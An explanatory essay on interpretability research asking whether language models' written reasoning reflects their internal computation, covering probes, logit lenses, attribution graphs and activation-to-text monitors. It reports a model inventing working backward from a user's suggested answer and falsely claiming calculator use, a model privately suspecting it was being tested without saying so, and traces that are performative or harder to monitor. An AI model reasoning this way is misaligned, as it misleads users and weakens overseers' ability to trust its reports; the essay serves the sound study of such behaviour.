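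Even when a probe reads a model's activations correctly, it shows only that the information is present, not that the model used it. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, reduces much of the field to the questions of what a network knows and what it uses. Suppose the pencil prompt contains the line "Another student got 142", and the model answers 142. A probe might still find the correct answer, 138, in the activations if the model worked it out but didn't use it.

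Researchers can test whether a model uses its intermediate result by changing it from 168 to 178 and checking whether the answer moves from 138 to 148. As an invented example, suppose a probe finds 168 in 90% of models that compute the answer and in 50% of those that copy it, since a model that copies may still do the multiplication. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, which raises a 50% probability that the model computes the answer to 64%. If the edit produces 148 in 80% of the models that compute and 2% of those that copy, the ratio is 40 and the probability rises from 50% to 98%. The edit has to be modest, because a large enough change to the activations can make a model output almost any word.

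### Plans that form before the first written step

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of hidden steps, used small models trained from scratch so that the researchers could control everything the models had seen. The models had about 100 million parameters and were trained on program-generated, school-style math problems. Each problem describes how quantities depend on one another, such as how the number of backpacks in a film studio depends on the number in a dance studio, and the model has to find one of them. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, which keeps the numbers small. The harder set has at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns, and the researchers kept the patterns used for testing out of the training data.

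The models solved 99% of new problems of the kind they had trained on. Models trained on solutions of at most 21 operations also solved most problems that needed up to 32. They almost never wrote an unnecessary step. If a problem defines X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2 and the goal is to find Y, the shortest solution computes X and then Y, skipping E. A model that writes this solution must have worked out which values it needs before it begins.

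Probes detected that plan by the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They could identify which quantities the answer required with 95.5% to 99.6% accuracy on the harder set when the question came last. A probe could also identify which quantities depended on which others before the question appeared, although nothing in the training solutions required the model to work this out. The same probes did much worse on networks with random parameters.

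The probes also detected some errors before the models made them. When Ye and colleagues changed existing problems to ask for a different quantity, the models wrote some unnecessary steps. For 51% to 83% of those steps, depending on the problem set, the probe had already marked the quantity as needed, even though it was wrong about at most 10% of quantities overall. This is stronger evidence than a probe reading alone, because it predicted a specific mistake. But the probe showed the error at the first faulty step of a wrong solution only about 40% to 60% of the time, so many mistakes came from something else or from a part of the model that the probe couldn't read.

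Ye and colleagues did not test whether altering the plan inside the model would change the solution, and they avoid claiming that their findings carry over to models like GPT-4. They do report that a 16-layer network solved longer problems than a 4-layer network twice its size, as one would expect if hidden steps have to happen one layer after another.

### Answers that form before the text commits to one

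Researchers can test how early in a reasoning model's trace the answer becomes readable inside the model. In *Reasoning Theater* (ICML 2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues at Goodfire and Harvard compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace.

The first method was an *attention probe* on the activations, which learns how much weight to give each token in the trace so far and reads the weighted combination. The researchers used it because an ordinary probe, which reads a single token, did little better than chance, presumably because no one token reliably carries the answer through thousands of words. The second method was forced answering. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash served as a text monitor, reading the unfinished trace and either naming the answer the model had settled on or replying "N/A".

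The researchers tested all three methods (the probe, the forced answers and the monitor) on two open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from a cleaned-up version of the MMLU exam, which mostly requires recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, which need several steps. On the MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the first line, and the monitor took much longer to reach the same accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began with low accuracy and improved together.

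The researchers divided the traces into twentieths and compared how fast each method's accuracy rose. A gap near zero between the two rates means the text and the internal reading became more informative at about the same pace.

| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, exam | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
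| gpt-oss-120b, exam | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

DeepSeek-R1 shows the clearest contrast between easy and hard questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap on hard questions is still about half as large as on easy ones, so difficulty doesn't fully explain it. The measure compares how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise, so it misses a constant difference between them. If the probe's accuracy rose from 30% to 90% while the monitor's rose from 20% to 80%, the gap would be zero even though the monitor was ten points behind throughout.

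Boppana and colleagues call the text a model writes after its answer has formed *performative*. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe had given option B a probability over 90% from the start, and it stayed there. They attribute this partly to training, which rewards correct answers. This reward tends to keep a trace on topic and mostly true, but doesn't encourage the model to keep it short or state its conclusion early.

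When a probe can read the answer at the start, the model may have recalled the fact that the question asks for, which is a proper way to answer a factual question, or calculated the answer silently. It may also have picked the likeliest option without using the question, as Balepur's group found that models often can on MMLU. The probe predicts which option the model will choose but doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

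The probe's early accuracy also depended on model size. It was lower in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and it started near chance in the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The same exam question can therefore require written reasoning from one model and almost none from another. This fits the earlier finding by Lanham and colleagues that larger models rely less on their written reasoning.

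The probe was accurate enough to be useful in practice. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence on an exam question, and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. Most of the skipped text would have made little difference to the score, but the 3% loss in accuracy is a reason not to call it useless, because a second look occasionally catches an error.

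### Do "wait" and "aha" mean anything?

Reasoning traces contain many apparent changes of mind. A skeptic could call these a habit of style, learned because such phrases tend to occur in successful traces. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark every step where DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization. They then separated out the 215 of 522 exam traces in which the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout.

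These turns occurred 0.020 times per step in the confident traces and 0.045 times per step in the others, so a "wait" is about 2.25 times as common when the model's answer is open to change. This is real but modest evidence. It is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that such turns appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, since a model that is certain throughout still writes one about every 50 steps.

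The timing is even less clear. The researchers checked whether a turn in the text came within ten steps of a 20-point shift in the probe's confidence. For DeepSeek-R1 on exam questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as elsewhere. The pattern disappeared on the science questions, and for gpt-oss-120b the written turn seemed to come before the shift more often than after it. Changing the window or the threshold changed the results a good deal, and the researchers conclude that there is no simple relation between the turns and the shifts.

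Some individual cases still give convincing evidence that the written reasoning helps determine the answer. In one, the model was asked what a print statement does in Python 3. The probe first indicated the answer that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model worked through the options. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched answers.

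### Checking every step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the same mismatch step by step in nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. They used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output stage to the activations of an earlier layer, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. At each step, they checked whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had appeared in the text. Their score is the share of steps on which the two checks agree.

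Suppose a trace for the pencil problem has five steps. The internal probability of 138 passes 0.3 at step 2, and 138 first appears in the text at step 4. The two agree at steps 1, 4 and 5, so the score is 60%. The measured average was 61.9%, and scores varied far more by benchmark than by model. Agreement for Qwen2.5-32B was 78% on graduate science questions and 4% on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles.

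The average is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two unrelated yes-or-no signals, each "yes" half the time, would agree on 50% of steps. An average of 61.9% could mean that traces match the model's calculation poorly, or that the logit lens detects answers unreliably. The text check is also crude, because a trace that lists all the options mentions the correct one whether or not the model has chosen it. Other lens-like methods mostly agreed with the logit lens readings, which reduces the concern about the lens but not the one about the text check.

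Of 168,302 mismatches, 58.0% were steps where the internal probability hardly changed while the trace continued. Li and colleagues call these confabulated steps and interpret them as text written after the model has settled on an answer. When they replaced these steps with other text, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighboring or random steps hurt accuracy more. This supports their interpretation and agrees with the evidence from edited traces that many steps do not affect the answer.

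They also cut traces at these steps, and accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut at random. This is weaker evidence, because steps written after the answer has formed usually come late in the trace, and a late cut keeps more of the useful work.

Another experiment intervened on the activations themselves. Let **h** be the activations at some layer and **d** the direction, of length 1, that corresponds to the answer word. The researchers replaced **h** with

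**h** − α(**h** · **d**)**d**

With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of **h** that points toward the answer. In a 32-billion-parameter model on the planning puzzles, the change made up to 55% of answers (11 of 20) switch between right and wrong. But the 55% is the largest effect among the four strengths tested, which were 1, 3, 5 and 10. If the part pointing toward the answer has size 2, α = 10 turns it into −18, which pushes the model hard away from the answer instead of just removing a preference for it.

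The experiment shows that the signal the lens reads is connected to the output, but it can't show how the signal got there. Whether the model recalls the answer or calculates it, its internal state has to point toward the answer word by the last layers, so removing that direction would disrupt the answer in both cases.

### Tracing a calculation from question to answer

To tell calculation from recall, researchers need the steps in between. Lindsey and colleagues looked for these in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method they call attribution graphs. It has four stages:

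1. They train a second network to imitate parts of the model, using 30 million *features*. Many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".
2. They run a prompt through this *replacement model*. Wherever it differs from the original, they add a correction that makes the numbers match but explains nothing. They also copy over the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.
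3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, drop the weak links, and group related features by hand.
4. They return to the original model, suppress or activate a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last stage matters most, because the graph describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original. In the Dallas question, suppressing the features for "Dallas" weakened those for "Texas" and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left those for "Texas" nearly unchanged and made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The two parts of the question therefore affected the answer separately, each as its meaning would suggest.

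The swap that made the model answer "Sacramento" was the most specific test. The researchers found the California features by running the same question about Oakland, then put them in place of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. If the model had only memorized "Dallas … Austin" as a phrase, this swap would not be expected to make it name California's capital. The researchers choose how strong each intervention is, and replacing Texas with places that aren't US states sometimes took a stronger one. This may mean that such places fit the circuit less naturally.

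The same method can separate honest working from invented working. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model three calculations:

| Problem | What the graph showed | Effect of changing the user's suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | The model took the square root of 64 | None, since the model always reached 8 |
| cos(23423) | No sign of a calculation, though the model claimed to have used a calculator | Not applicable |
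| cos(23423), to be multiplied by 5, where the user reports getting 4 | The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine | The working changed to reach the new suggestion |

In the last case, the written steps go from the cosine to the multiplication to 4, but the model calculated backward from 4. Suppressing the features for "4", for "5" or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. A cue test would have shown that the hint affected the answer. The graph also shows how, including the division by 5, which makes it hard to read the working as an honest mistake.

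Another prompt hid a word in the initials of a phrase and asked the model to put the letters together. The model wrote the word correctly, but the graph showed separate operations each contributing a letter, with no feature for the whole word until the model had written it. The model had not combined the letters into a meaning before writing them. Editing the phrase could not have revealed this, because the output depended on the prompt in exactly the right way.

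### What tracing leaves out

The published cases come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well. Even in those cases, the researchers say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In the cosine case, the researchers chose the prompt with a clear guess about what they would find, which is easier than searching an ordinary conversation for a problem nobody suspects.

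Researchers can't estimate how often the model reasons if they get a readable graph for only a quarter of the questions they try. Suppose they try 100 questions, get 25 readable graphs, and find intermediate steps in 20 of them. The true share of questions with intermediate steps could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the unreadable cases had them, to 95%, if all of them did.

A missing step in a graph is similarly ambiguous. The team found features for planned rhymes in about half the poems it examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked a feature for the planned word. For the same reason, the team couldn't rule out that the model did a hidden calculation when it claimed to use a calculator. The method also doesn't explain attention. It shows that the model used the 4 in the user's message but not why the model attended to it, which is arguably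 what we most want to know about a model that defers to users.

All these tests require access to the model's internals. Ye and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 made the same kinds of mistake as their small models, but they couldn't probe it to find out whether the cause was the same. Boppana's and Li's groups worked with open-weight models. Only the developer can run these tests on the strongest commercial systems, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's report or repeat the experiment on a different model.

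### From full explanation to readable summaries

Anthropic's interpretability team, which built attribution graphs, announced on December 3, 2026, that fully explaining models is no longer its top priority. The team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable parts and describe how those parts interact, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully describing a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better.

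Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of the work silently, any test that relies on traces will reveal less about where an answer came from, however carefully researchers edit the traces.

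*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems. Astral Codex Ten gives some of the background, reporting that different teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results, and that a feature that seemed to stand for "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion.

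Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disagrees with the pessimists. In October 2026 he argued that a network's neurons are already its readable parts, and estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. *I Can See Everything*, a post by thezvi, reports that some people at OpenAI called the result historic, while several interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine. The post considers the work important but oversold. If the estimate holds, activations will be easier to read, but answering Bau's other question, what the model uses the information for, will still require interventions.

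Anthropic now favors tools that describe a model's activations in sentences instead of breaking them into parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy receives a set of activations and writes a description of them. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

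Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account for general readers, explains that descriptions are judged by the quality of the reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong. This measure is imperfect because the second copy could learn to respond to phrasing that means little to a person, and a false detail doesn't hurt the reconstruction if the second copy doesn't use it. As with written traces, a fluent description can be plausible without being faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward readability or faithfulness.

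The researchers found that descriptions of the activations of three Claude models became more informative as training went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions of its activations indicated that it sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't write this, and the researchers confirmed this with independent methods.

A simpler kind of tool lists single words instead of sentences. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's output, averages this over many texts, and uses the result to translate activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest parts of the average. It recovered the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier lenses, though they call this result preliminary. On the Dallas question, such a tool might list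 "Texas" without anyone drawing a graph, but researchers would still need to change the model's internal representation of "Texas" to learn whether the answer depended on it.

Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors on its deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
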